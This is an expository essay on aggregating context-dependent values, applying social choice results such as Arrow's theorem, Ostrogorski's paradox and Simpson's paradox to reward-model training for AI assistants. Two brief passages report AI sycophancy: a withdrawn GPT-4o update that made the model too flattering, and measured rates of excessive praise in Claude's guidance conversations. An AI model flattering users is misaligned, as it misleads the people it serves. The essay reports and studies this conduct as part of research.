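# Aggregating Values That Depend on Context, and How Situations Are Divided into Contexts

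## Contexts, values and collective decisions: the basic setup

Context-dependent value aggregation is the problem of combining many people's judgments into collective decisions when those judgments change with the situation. Someone may want a colleague to be frank in a technical review and tactful at a funeral. A group can decide about reviews and funerals separately, or it can pool all its judgments and adopt one policy for both. The two procedures sometimes give opposite results, and the results also depend on which situations the group treats as the same kind.

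The wider field is social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into a decision. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet studied voting methods in France in the 1780s, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern form in 1951. Artificial intelligence researchers have since taken it up, because developers train language models on the judgments of many people who disagree. Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than the true moral theory. Gabriel was writing about disagreement between people, but one person's judgments also differ from one situation to the next, and a fair procedure has to account for that too.

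### People, cases and contexts

The setup has a group of people, a set of options and a set of cases. A *case* is a situation in which someone must choose an option. A *context* is a category of cases that the group decides together, and a *partition* divides all cases into contexts so that each case falls in exactly one.

Real categories fit this definition only roughly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sorted about 38,000 conversations with the company's AI assistant, Claude, into nine domains, such as health, careers and relationships. The nine domains covered 98% of the conversations, and a conversation that touched several went under the most prominent one. A request for help with both a eulogy and the code for a memorial website could plausibly be classed under either task, but a partition puts it under only one.

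The contexts are numbered from 1 to $k$, and $p_j(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer option $a$ to option $b$ in context $j$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use the same quantity for a single prompt to a language model, where it is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another. Each context also has a weight $w_j$ for how common it is or how much it matters, and the weights add up to 1. An *aggregation rule* $F$ takes a set of such shares and returns one option.

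*Within-context aggregation* applies the rule once per context. Context $j$ gets the option $F(p_j)$, and different contexts may get different options. *Global aggregation* first averages the judgments over all contexts,

$$\bar p(a,b) = w_1\,p_1(a,b) + \dots + w_k\,p_k(a,b),$$

and then applies the rule a single time, so that every context gets $F(\bar p)$. The weights affect only the global answer. A group that decides context by context never has to say how much one context matters compared with another.

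Within-context and global aggregation differ only in how widely they pool cases. Within-context aggregation already pools the cases in any context that contains more than one, and global aggregation is the same procedure with all cases placed in a single context.

### An example: blunt or gentle

Suppose ten people say whether an AI assistant should be blunt or gentle. In code review, where the assistant comments on a programmer's work, six want it blunt and four want it gentle. In conversations about grief, one wants it blunt and nine want it gentle.

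| | Blunt | Gentle | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 6 | 4 | Blunt |
| Grief | 1 | 9 | Gentle |
| Pooled, equal weights | 7 | 13 | Gentle everywhere |
| Pooled, code review counted five times | 31 | 29 | Blunt everywhere |

If the group decides the two contexts separately, it chooses bluntness in code review and gentleness in grief. That outcome agrees with 15 of the 20 judgments, 6 about code review and 9 about grief. At least five of the ten people hold both of these views, since at most one of the six who want bluntness in code review can also want it in grief.

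If the group pools its judgments with equal weights, gentleness wins by 13 to 7. The assistant is then gentle in code review as well, although six people in ten want it to be blunt there. Suppose instead that code reviews are five times as common as conversations about grief, and that the group weights contexts by how common they are. Bluntness then gets 5 × 6 + 1 = 31 and gentleness gets 5 × 4 + 9 = 29, so the assistant is blunt with the bereaved, although nine people in ten want it to be gentle with them. In the notation above, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6, and the pooled share for bluntness is 31/60, or about 0.52. The two options tie at 25 each when code reviews are four times as common, and bluntness wins above that ratio. The last two rows of the table differ only in the mix of conversations, since everyone's judgments stay the same.

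Such a ratio is hard to settle on because it depends on how conversations are divided into contexts. Anthropic (2026), in the March edition of its Economic Index, attributed 35% of conversations on Claude.ai to computing and mathematical tasks, while the company's study of personal guidance put guidance-seeking at roughly 6%. If these are crude stand-ins for code review and grief, the ratio is almost six to one, and bluntness wins everywhere given the ten people's votes. But the group might instead separate personal conversations from all others. Anthropic (2026) reported in the June edition that personal use makes up around 35% of conversations on weekdays, which brings the ratio below two to one, so gentleness wins everywhere. Personal use rises to just under half at weekends, so weights based on frequency would also change between weekdays and weekends.

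A group could also weight contexts by potential harm instead of frequency. If it held that a careless word to a mourner does more harm than a careless word about a variable name, it could weight grief well above its share of conversations. Someone would have to choose that weight, because usage logs don't contain it. The way situations are divided into contexts can also introduce weights unintentionally. Suppose the group splits code review into five contexts, one per programming language, and the six-to-four division holds in all five. If every context then counts equally, the pooled result is 31 to 29 for bluntness, just as if code reviews were five times as common.

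Companies set single defaults for very large groups. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention pooling across contexts, so the episode is better evidence of how many people one default can affect than of what pooling does. One of OpenAI's remedies was to let users choose from several default personalities, which divides the problem by person. Within-context aggregation instead divides it by situation, so all ten people in the example get the same manner in code review, including the four who wanted a different one.

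A pooled figure can also be correct and still describe particular contexts badly. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in Claude's answers to people seeking guidance. The rate was 9% overall, but 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

### Rules and requirements

The example relies on *majority rule*, which chooses the option that more people prefer. With three or more options, majority rule compares them two at a time, and the results may not produce a consistent ranking. For example, three people could be choosing between blunt, gentle and a third manner, questioning, in which the assistant mostly replies with questions. From best to worst, the first person ranks them blunt, gentle, questioning. The second ranks them gentle, questioning, blunt, and the third ranks them questioning, blunt,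 gentle. Two of the three prefer blunt to gentle, two prefer gentle to questioning, and two prefer questioning to blunt. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whichever manner the group picks, a majority prefers another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a result, published by Duncan Black in 1948, that rules out cycles in some cases. If the options lie along a line, such as cost or temperature, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies to either side of their favourite, then majority rule with an odd number of voters always yields a consistent ranking. Degrees of bluntness might lie on such a line, but questioning has no obvious place on it.

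The *Borda score* avoids cycles by rating each option by how often people prefer it to another available option chosen at random. With two options, the Borda winner is also the majority winner. With more, the score favours widely acceptable options, and Halpern and colleagues note that a compromise no subgroup strongly objects to can score higher than an option backed by a narrower majority.

The score also has a well-known weakness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with three voters and four options. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. Each option is compared with the other three on each ballot, which makes nine comparisons. B wins eight and A wins seven, so B comes first. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B wins only six and A comes first, although no voter has reversed the order of A and B.

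That result violates *independence*, the requirement that the verdict on one question depend only on judgments about that question. In Arrow's version, the collective ranking of A against B should depend only on how people rank A against B. Applied to contexts, the requirement is that the verdict on code review depend only on judgments about code review. Within-context aggregation meets this requirement automatically, but global aggregation does not. In the equal-weights count, if four of the nine people who want gentleness in grief changed their minds, bluntness would win by 11 to 9. The assistant's manner in code review would then change too, even though nobody had reconsidered code review.

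*Unanimity*, also called the weak Pareto principle, requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective. Majority rule and the Borda score satisfy it when the group applies them to a single set of rankings. Arrow thought the principle hardly open to debate, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it can conflict with letting each person's own preference decide matters in their private sphere.

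Arrow proved that with more than two options, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while also respecting unanimity and independence and having no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail. Majority rule can produce inconsistent rankings, and the Borda score violates independence. The theorem applies to procedures that use only rankings. If people instead grade the options, for instance as "good" or "terrible", and the group compares median grades, it can meet versions of all the conditions restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow accepted that his framework had left this possibility out.

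### Why judgments differ between cases

The counts of 6 to 4 and 1 to 9 don't show why people judge the two contexts differently. There are at least three possible reasons, which a group can easily confuse.

Sometimes the same value leads to different choices because the facts differ. A person who wants the assistant to do whatever helps the listener most may think that bluntness helps a programmer with a bug but hurts a mourner. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, discuss Sen's example of a dinner guest who, out of politeness, always takes the second-largest slice of cake instead of the largest. The guest's choice depends on which other slices are on the plate, but the politeness doesn't change. In such cases, if the group redescribes its options and votes on "say what helps most" instead of "be blunt", a single global answer may serve both contexts.

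In other cases different values apply. People may ask only whether a code review is accurate, and only whether a conversation about grief comforts. Dietrich and List represent this with a function that picks out the properties the chooser cares about on each occasion, and one fixed ranking over bundles of properties. For example, only some occasions make a person think about diet. They suggest that such shifts often lie behind framing effects, in which a mere change of wording reverses a choice, though they don't claim that every such shift is irrational. This caveat matters when aggregating within contexts, because a judgment specific to one context may reflect a real difference between situations or only what people happened to notice when asked.

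The same values may also apply in every context but with different weights. Honesty and kindness may both matter in code review and in grief, but honesty may count for more in code review. Szabo and Modgil (2026) give a numerical example in *Accounting for Context*. A small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. One holds an unconscious patient, and the other holds scarce insulin that might save many people later. The population gives a weight of 0.6 to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for well-being, and 0.4 to deontology, which judges them by rules such as helping people in immediate danger. But the robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast about the insulin is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the utilitarian weight for the insulin room by 0.1 and leave the deontological weight unchanged. This gives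 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87. For the patient's room, where the forecast is reliable, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Szabo and Modgil stipulate the factor of 0.1, which directly determines the size of the shift.

Whether independence across contexts is desirable depends partly on why people's views differ between contexts. If one value underlies their views on both grief and code review, their judgments about grief are evidence about code review, and a procedure that ignores those judgments loses information. If the underlying values are unrelated, judgments about grief tell the group little about code review, and it is hard to defend letting them decide the group's position on it.

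### Partition, weights and rule

Every procedure of this kind requires choosing a partition of the cases, a weight for each context and an aggregation rule. The weights have no effect in within-context aggregation, and global aggregation uses a partition with only one context, but using either method is still a choice.

Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses the partition, the weights or the rule. Developers who train a language model on human comparisons typically fit one scoring function to judgments that Halpern and colleagues describe as "aggregated across users and contexts". The function takes the prompt as an input, so it can in principle score bluntness differently in a reply about code and a reply about grief. The effective partition is whatever distinctions the function learns to make. The weights depend on how many comparisons of each kind the developers happened to collect. Under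 idealised conditions, the rule ranks the responses to a prompt by their Borda scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens the training objective to a "hidden ballot box" and lists "context erasure" among the resulting problems.

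## When aggregating by context and aggregating globally disagree

If a group chooses one option for all its cases by adding up scores with fixed weights, the way it divides those cases doesn't affect which option wins. Many other procedures lack this property. The proof for addition is short and shows which conditions must fail for the division to matter.

### Adding scores with fixed weights

Suppose option $a$ has a score $s_c(a)$ in each case $c$, such as the number of people who favour it there, and each case has its own weight $v_c$. The score of $a$ in a context $C$ is the weighted sum over the cases in that context:

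$$S_C(a) = \sum_{c \in C} v_c\, s_c(a).$$

If one option must serve all cases, the group picks the option with the highest sum of context scores. Every case falls in exactly one context, so this sum counts each case once:

$$S_{C_1}(a) + \dots + S_{C_k}(a) = \sum_{\text{all } c} v_c\, s_c(a).$$

The right-hand side does not mention contexts. Redrawing them therefore leaves every option's total unchanged, and the winner with it.

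If each context may have its own option, the partition does matter, but only in one direction. Suppose the group splits a context $C$ into $D$ and $E$, and let $a^*$ be the best option for $C$ as a whole. Then

$$S_C(a^*) = S_D(a^*) + S_E(a^*) \le \max_a S_D(a) + \max_a S_E(a).$$

Splitting a context in two never lowers the total, and it raises the total exactly when no option is best in both halves. In the blunt-or-gentle example, deciding separately satisfied 15 of the 20 judgments, while gentleness everywhere satisfied 13. Some people can still lose from a split, as the four who wanted gentle code reviews did. The comparison also leaves out the effort of finding out what people think about ever narrower kinds of case.

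Both proofs assume that weights belong to cases, so they do not apply if every context counts equally, as in the earlier example of code review split by programming language.

They also assume that each context's full score goes into the overall result. *Two-stage discrete aggregation* (Nermuth, 1992) notes that averaging numbers at every stage is usually harmless, but shows that rounding at each stage can reverse a ranking. A university averages a student's four exam grades in each of five subjects, rounds each average to a subject grade, then averages the subject grades and rounds again. Grade 1 is the best, and halves round in the student's favour. One student averages 1.5 in three subjects and 2.5 in two, which gives subject grades of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 and an overall grade of 1. Another averages 1 in two subjects and 1.75 in three, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 and an overall grade of 2.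 But the second student did better across all twenty exams, averaging 1.45 against the first student's 1.9. If the university rounded only once, at the end, the first student would get a 2 and the second a 1.

### Ostrogorski's paradox

Majority voting rounds much more coarsely, since a 3 to 2 vote and a 5 to 0 vote produce the same verdict. Suppose five voters each take side X or side Y on each of three issues, and each voter's overall favourite is the side they agree with on more issues.

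| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 |

Y wins every issue, but three of the five voters side with X. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt published this result in 1976, according to *The Ostrogorski Paradox* (Kelly 1989). They named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had argued against settling many issues in a single contest. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published a related version in the same year.

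Of the 15 judgments in the table, 9 are for Y. The three X voters each favor X by 2 to 1, while the two Y voters each favor Y by 3 to 0, and a count of voters doesn't reflect this difference in margins.

If the issues are contexts, within-context aggregation chooses Y in all three, and global aggregation also chooses Y, by 9 to 6. X wins only if each person first picks one policy for all contexts and the group then counts those picks. A survey of which manner people want from an assistant overall can therefore contradict a survey taken context by context, even when the second survey gives the same answer in every context. Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, describes the outcome as "not stable with respect to the level of aggregation". Both counts are correct, but pooling satisfies more judgments, while counting overall verdicts gives more people the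 policy they prefer in most contexts.

Nermuth reinterprets the same table as the votes of 15 citizens in five states of three citizens each. A constitutional amendment then wins in three of the five states, although the citizens oppose it by 9 to 6. Changing the majority threshold would not solve the problem. Nermuth considers every rule for yes-or-no questions that respects unanimity, treats people alike and never turns against an answer because it gained support. Under such a rule, the result of a two-stage vote does not depend on how people are divided into groups only if one of the two answers prevails whenever a single person gives it, so that anyone who gives that answer can veto the other. A similar theorem holds for grades on any finite scale.

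How voters are divided into blocks can change the result even when they rank the options, which gives more information than voting yes or no. In *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, Mori (2026) considers rules that produce a ranking for each block, replace every member's ranking with the block's, and then aggregate again. Mori proves that with four or more options and an unlimited supply of possible voters, no such rule can respect unanimity, treat voters alike and treat options alike while giving a result that doesn't depend on the blocks.

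The Borda score fails this test, as Mori shows with three voters. The first puts x above everything else, the second is indifferent between all options, and the third puts y above everything else. When all three votes are counted together, x and y tie. If the first two voters form a block, the block ranks x on top, so the indifferent voter counts as a supporter of x, and x wins. But if the block passed on its Borda points instead of its ranking, x and y would still tie, by the proof for added scores. So whether the Borda score is sensitive to the partition depends on whether the blocks pass on rankings or points.

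Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, finds the same pattern in Ostrogorski's paradox, Condorcet cycles and the doctrinal paradox, where a court's majorities on the premises of a case contradict its majority on the conclusion. In all three, each person's answers obey a constraint that links three or more yes-or-no questions, but the majority's answers break it. In Ostrogorski's paradox, the constraint is that the overall verdict must match most of the issue verdicts. Majority rule can't break a constraint that links only two questions at a time, because any two majorities share at least one member, and that member would have broken it too.

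Large majorities rule out the conflict in the table. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) extends an older result, the rule of three-fourths, to issues of unequal weight. Under this rule, if the winning side's share of the vote averages at least three-quarters across the issues, most voters can't be on the losing side of most issues. When the issues have equal weight, that average equals the voters' average rate of agreement with the winning positions. If more than half the voters agreed less than half the time, the average would be below ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, even if everyone else agreed every time. The average in the table is only three-fifths.

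Simulations suggest that the paradox is rare when opinions are random. Kelly drew 100,000 random sets of opinions for each combination of voters and issues. With three issues, the paradox appeared in 1.5% of draws with five voters and 3.6% with 21. With seven issues, it stayed below 0.7%. In *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, the probability for large electorates and three issues never reaches 2%, and the paradox can't occur with two issues. Kelly's figures are higher partly because one candidate in the simulation always takes the majority's side on each issue, rather than holding positions fixed in advance. But people's views about different contexts aren't random, and Kelly notes that real elections almost never reveal enough about voters' opinions to check for the paradox.

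### When two groups agree

*Reinforcement*, also called consistency, is a standard axiom in social choice theory. It requires that if two separate groups choose the same winner, their union chooses it too. If there are ties, the union must choose exactly the options that both groups chose.

*Scoring rules* satisfy it. They give an option a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, for example 2, 1 and 0 for first, second and third under the Borda score, or 1, 0 and 0 if only first places count. An option with the most points in each of two groups also has the most in the combined group, because each option's total is the sum of its points in the two groups.

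John Smith and H. Peyton Young showed in the 1970s that scoring rules are essentially the only rules with this property. As *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) recounts, Young's 1975 result also requires the rule to treat voters alike, treat options alike, and not let a small group override a sufficiently large one. Smith's 1973 result concerns rules that return a whole ranking. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) singles out consistency as the condition that separates scoring rules from other rules for choosing one winner. Young had also characterised the Borda score itself in 1974, using axioms that *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) lists as consistency, equal treatment of options, agreement with a lone voter, and a complete tie whenever every pair of options ties.

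A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists satisfies reinforcement. Their proof used 13 voters. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) used a computer search to show that with three options, a rule can meet both conditions for up to seven voters but no more.

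*Maximin*, which picks the option whose worst pairwise result is least bad, can choose the same option in two groups but a different one when the groups are combined. In a group of ten, four people rank the options A, B, C from best to worst, three rank them B, C, A and three rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 7 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 4. Every option loses once, and A wins because its defeat is the narrowest. In a second group, of five, three people rank the options A, C, B and two rank them C, A, B. A beats both rivals and wins. But in the combined group of 15, C beats both A and B by 8 to 7, so C wins. Maximin chose A in the first group despite the 6 to 4 majority for C over A, and in the combined group that majority outweighs the second group's 3 to 2 majority for A over C. If A had beaten every rival in both groups, it would also have beaten every rival in the combined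 group.

Contexts differ from electorates in several ways that affect the axiom, including how they are weighted. Merging electorates counts each voter once, so the group sizes fix the weights, but someone must choose the weights when contexts are merged. If the same option wins in every context, a scoring rule also picks it in the pooled count under any positive weights, provided each context's weight is the same for every option. Maximin may pick it under some weights but not others. Suppose ten people judge two contexts, and their rankings divide in the same proportions as in the two groups above. Under maximin, A wins in both contexts, but C wins the pooled count whenever the first context has between half and four-fifths of the total weight.

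The same people also judge every context, whereas voters in separate electorates each cast only one ballot. Each person can therefore reach an overall verdict that differs from the results in individual contexts. This is how, in Ostrogorski's paradox, Y can win every context while most people favour X overall.

Finally, reinforcement applies only when the parts agree. Two towns that favor different candidates for the same office still have to combine their votes. But a group that wants bluntness in code review and gentleness in conversations about grief can often keep those contexts separate, and reinforcement is no reason to pool them.

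### Simpson's paradox

Fixed weights have so far applied equally to every option. When they don't, an option can be better in every part and worse overall, which is *Simpson's paradox*. A well-known medical comparison of two treatments for kidney stones gave these success rates:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
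| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on both small and large stones, but B did better overall. Doctors had used A mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat, and B mostly on small ones. Large stones therefore make up 75% of the weight in A's overall rate and 23% in B's.

With common weights the reversal disappears. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. Applying those proportions to both treatments gives A a success rate of about 83% and B about 78%, almost exactly the overall figures with the treatments swapped. This holds in general. If $r_j(A) > r_j(B)$ in every part $j$, and both options have the same positive weights $w_j$, then

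$$\sum_j w_j\, r_j(A) - \sum_j w_j\, r_j(B) = \sum_j w_j\,[\,r_j(A) - r_j(B)\,] > 0.$$

Global aggregation as defined earlier can't produce a Simpson reversal between two options, because the share $p_j(a,b)$ compares both of them in the same context and has a single weight $w_j$. But a reversal can appear in usage data if, for example, programmers rate nearly every reply highly, mourners rate few replies highly, and an assistant is usually blunt with programmers and gentle with mourners. Blunt replies could then have the higher average rating even if gentle replies were rated higher in both contexts.

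We can't tell from the table alone which figures to trust. Stone size is fixed before treatment and affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome, so a patient choosing a treatment should compare results within each size group. But if a treatment worked partly by moving patients from one group to the other, comparing within groups would hide part of its effect.

### Weights that differ between actions

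Szabo and Modgil build a procedure in which the weights differ between options by design, and prove that it can violate unanimity. An ethical theory $t$ gives each action $x$ a number $t(x)$, its *choiceworthiness*. Each theory has a positive weight $c(t)$, its *credence*, which represents the share of the population that endorses it. The credences add up to 1.

A *contextual feature* $g(x,t)$ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. A low value means that theory $t$ is a poor guide to action $x$ in the present circumstances. Szabo and Modgil discuss limited time and computing power, uncertain consequences, and novel situations that existing rules did not foresee. They also discuss whether a less demanding alternative makes an action more than duty requires. The main version of the procedure multiplies the credence by all the features and rescales:

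$$c_x(t) = \frac{c(t)\,\prod_l g_l(x,t)}{\sum_{t'} c(t')\,\prod_l g_l(x,t')}.$$

A more cautious version takes the smallest of these numbers instead of their product, so that a high value can't compensate for a low one. Either way, the procedure picks the action $x$ with the largest total $\sum_t c_x(t)\,t(x)$, where each action has its own set of weights $c_x$.

In a second version of the firefighting-robot example, with the insulin in the left room and the patient in the right, the two theories agree. Under act utilitarianism (credence 0.6), the robot calculates the consequences of each act. Under two-level utilitarianism (credence 0.4), it follows a rule where one applies and calculates otherwise. The robot has even less computing power than before, so the factor of 0.1 now applies to every evaluation based on calculation. These are the two evaluations of the left room and the act-utilitarian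 evaluation of the right room. The two-level evaluation of the right room rests on a rule about saving lives, so it keeps its full weight.

| | Left room: weight × score | Right room: weight × score |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 × 1 | 0.13 × 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 × 4 | 0.87 × 3 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room even though the left room scores higher under both theories, 1 to 0 under the act-utilitarian theory and 4 to 3 under the two-level theory. For the left room, both weights shrink by the same factor, so rescaling restores them to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, only the act-utilitarian weight shrinks, so the overall score depends mostly on the higher two-level score of 3.

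The general theorem states that a procedure can violate unanimity if it meets two conditions. First, whenever one theory's score for action $a$ exceeds the score that the same or another theory gives to action $b$, some set of weights puts $a$ ahead. Second, contextual features can turn the initial credences into any set of weights. For the proof, suppose every theory scores $a$ below $b$, but one theory's score for $a$ exceeds another theory's score for $b$. If nearly all the weight goes to the first theory when evaluating $a$, and nearly all of it to the second when evaluating $b$, then $a$ comes out ahead. Szabo and Modgil show that both the product and the minimum version meet the conditions.

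The failure comes from weights that differ between actions. If both actions have the same weights, the difference between the totals is $\sum_t c(t)\,[t(b) - t(a)]$, which is positive whenever every theory scores $b$ higher. In the robot's case, each theory scores the left room exactly 1 higher, so under any common weights the left room's total is also 1 higher. The totals are 2.2 and 1.2 with the initial credences, and about 3.61 and 2.61 with the right room's weights applied to both rooms. The weights can therefore vary with context by any amount without violating unanimity, provided the group sets them once for the whole situation.

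Weights that vary by action also make the result depend on where each theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both two-level scores changes them from 4 and 3 to 1 and 0. The theory still favours the left room by the same margin, but the totals are now 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. With common weights, shifting a theory's scale adds the same amount to every action's total, so the ranking stays the same. Szabo and Modgil set aside the question of how theories should get their scores, but their reversal depends on the answer because it requires a meaningful zero point for each theory.

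They interpret the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, and the arithmetic supports this. The theories correspond to the kidney stone sizes, the rooms to the treatments, and the credences to the mix of patients behind each treatment's overall rate. They illustrate the paradox with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men had the higher admission rate overall because women applied more often to competitive departments. They incorrectly state that women had the higher rate in every department. Among the six largest departments, women had the higher rate in four and men in two.

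The parallel does not support their conclusion that the violation is unproblematic. The sensible response to the kidney-stone data is to distrust the overall rates and choose the treatment that works better for both sizes of stone. The same response here would send the robot to the left room. The weights also have different origins. The mix of patients resulted from how doctors had assigned treatments, whereas Szabo and Modgil choose the credence adjustments because they think some evaluations deserve less trust.

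That reason has some force, because the left room scores higher under both theories on the basis of one doubtful forecast, that a military blockade will continue and insulin will stay scarce. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be. But the robot could allow for this by adjusting the scores instead of the weights. Suppose the forecast is right with probability $p$, and the insulin is worth nothing if the forecast is wrong. The left room then scores $p$ under act utilitarianism and $4p$ under two-level utilitarianism. If $p$ is below 0.75, the right room scores higher under two-level utilitarianism, so the two theories no longer agree. With the original credences, the totals are $2.2p$ for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient if $p$ is below about 0.55. It then reaches Szabo and Modgil's verdict without overriding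 a unanimous preference.

When a group sets its members' weights separately for each context, it is guaranteed to respect their unanimous preferences only within a context, and can override a preference they all share across contexts. Suppose two people score options A and B, and the group gives more weight in each context to the person who knows it best. In the first context, the first person favours A by 3 points and the second favours B by 2. In the second context, the first person favours B by 2 and the second favours A by 3. Summed over both contexts, each person prefers A by 1 point. But if the second person has 90% of the weight in the first context and the first person has 90% in the second, B wins each context by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 points. The group then chooses B in both contexts, although both members would rather have A in both.

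## What preference learning does when the context is missing from the data

Developers of language models rarely take a separate vote for each context. Instead, they fit a single scoring function, called a *reward model*, to people's comparisons. If the data omit a feature that changes people's answers, the fit pools the contexts that the feature would have separated, even if no one intended it.

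### Fitting scores to comparisons

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma(r(y) - r(z)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

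Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Each comparison in which someone preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$ adds a penalty of $\log(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))})$, and training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its original behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern and colleagues point out that if the model is allowed to drift far, a small gap in scores can shift a large amount of probability from one response to another. Small errors in aggregation can therefore have large effects.

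The Bradley–Terry model has one score per response, so it treats disagreement as noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the disagreement has a cause that the data don't record. They call such a cause *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is usually hidden, because developers pool comparisons anonymously. The criterion an annotator had in mind may be hidden too.

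A preference model can lack context even though it takes the prompt as input. Someone who asks "What do you think of this draft?" may have written a quarterly report or a poem for a dying parent, and the prompt may not show which.

With only two options, the fit reproduces global aggregation exactly. Suppose the developers receive the ten people's judgments about blunt and gentle replies without any record of the topic. With equal weights, gentleness wins 13 to 7, so the fit scores it higher by $\ln(13/7)$, or about 0.62. If code reviews are five times as common in the data, bluntness wins 31 to 29 and scores higher by about 0.07.

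### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda ranking

With more options, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda scores, that is, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Fix a prompt, and let $P(y \succ z)$ now stand for the actual share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. Assume that the data are unlimited and that the model can give each response any score it likes, independently of the others. Training then minimises

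$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

where $y$ and $z$ are random draws from the same pool of responses. Each pair turns up in both orders, and its combined contribution changes with $r(y)$ at a rate proportional to $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)$. At the minimum these rates must average to zero over all $z$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

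The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, and the left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. So the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda scores.

Ernst Zermelo derived the equation in 1929, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' interpretation, $P(y \succ z)$ is an average over the hidden context, meaning everything the data omit, so training applies the Borda rule to the pooled judgments. Because Borda scores add across contexts, the result doesn't depend on how the hidden contexts are divided, provided that annotators compare the same pairs at the same rates in all of them.

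Many developers replace the votes on each pair of responses with the majority's choice before fitting scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted scores then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes.

### When the Borda winner is not the best option on average

Suppose 60% of the people who ask about "this draft" have written something for work and 40% have written something personal. The reply can be blunt, gentle or questioning. People in the same situation agree on how good each reply is.

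| | Blunt | Gentle | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a work draft (60%) | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Value for a personal draft (40%) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

Bluntness has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the other manners. The fitted scores still rank gentleness first, because everyone prefers it to questioning, while only 60% prefer bluntness to questioning. The scores imply that 42% of people prefer bluntness to gentleness, although 60% do. If the data recorded the kind of draft, the assistant could be blunt about work and gentle about personal writing, which would give an average value of 6.8.

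Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average even when the majority favours the option with the higher average in every pair. Their example is a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but leaves a few without information they need to afford college.

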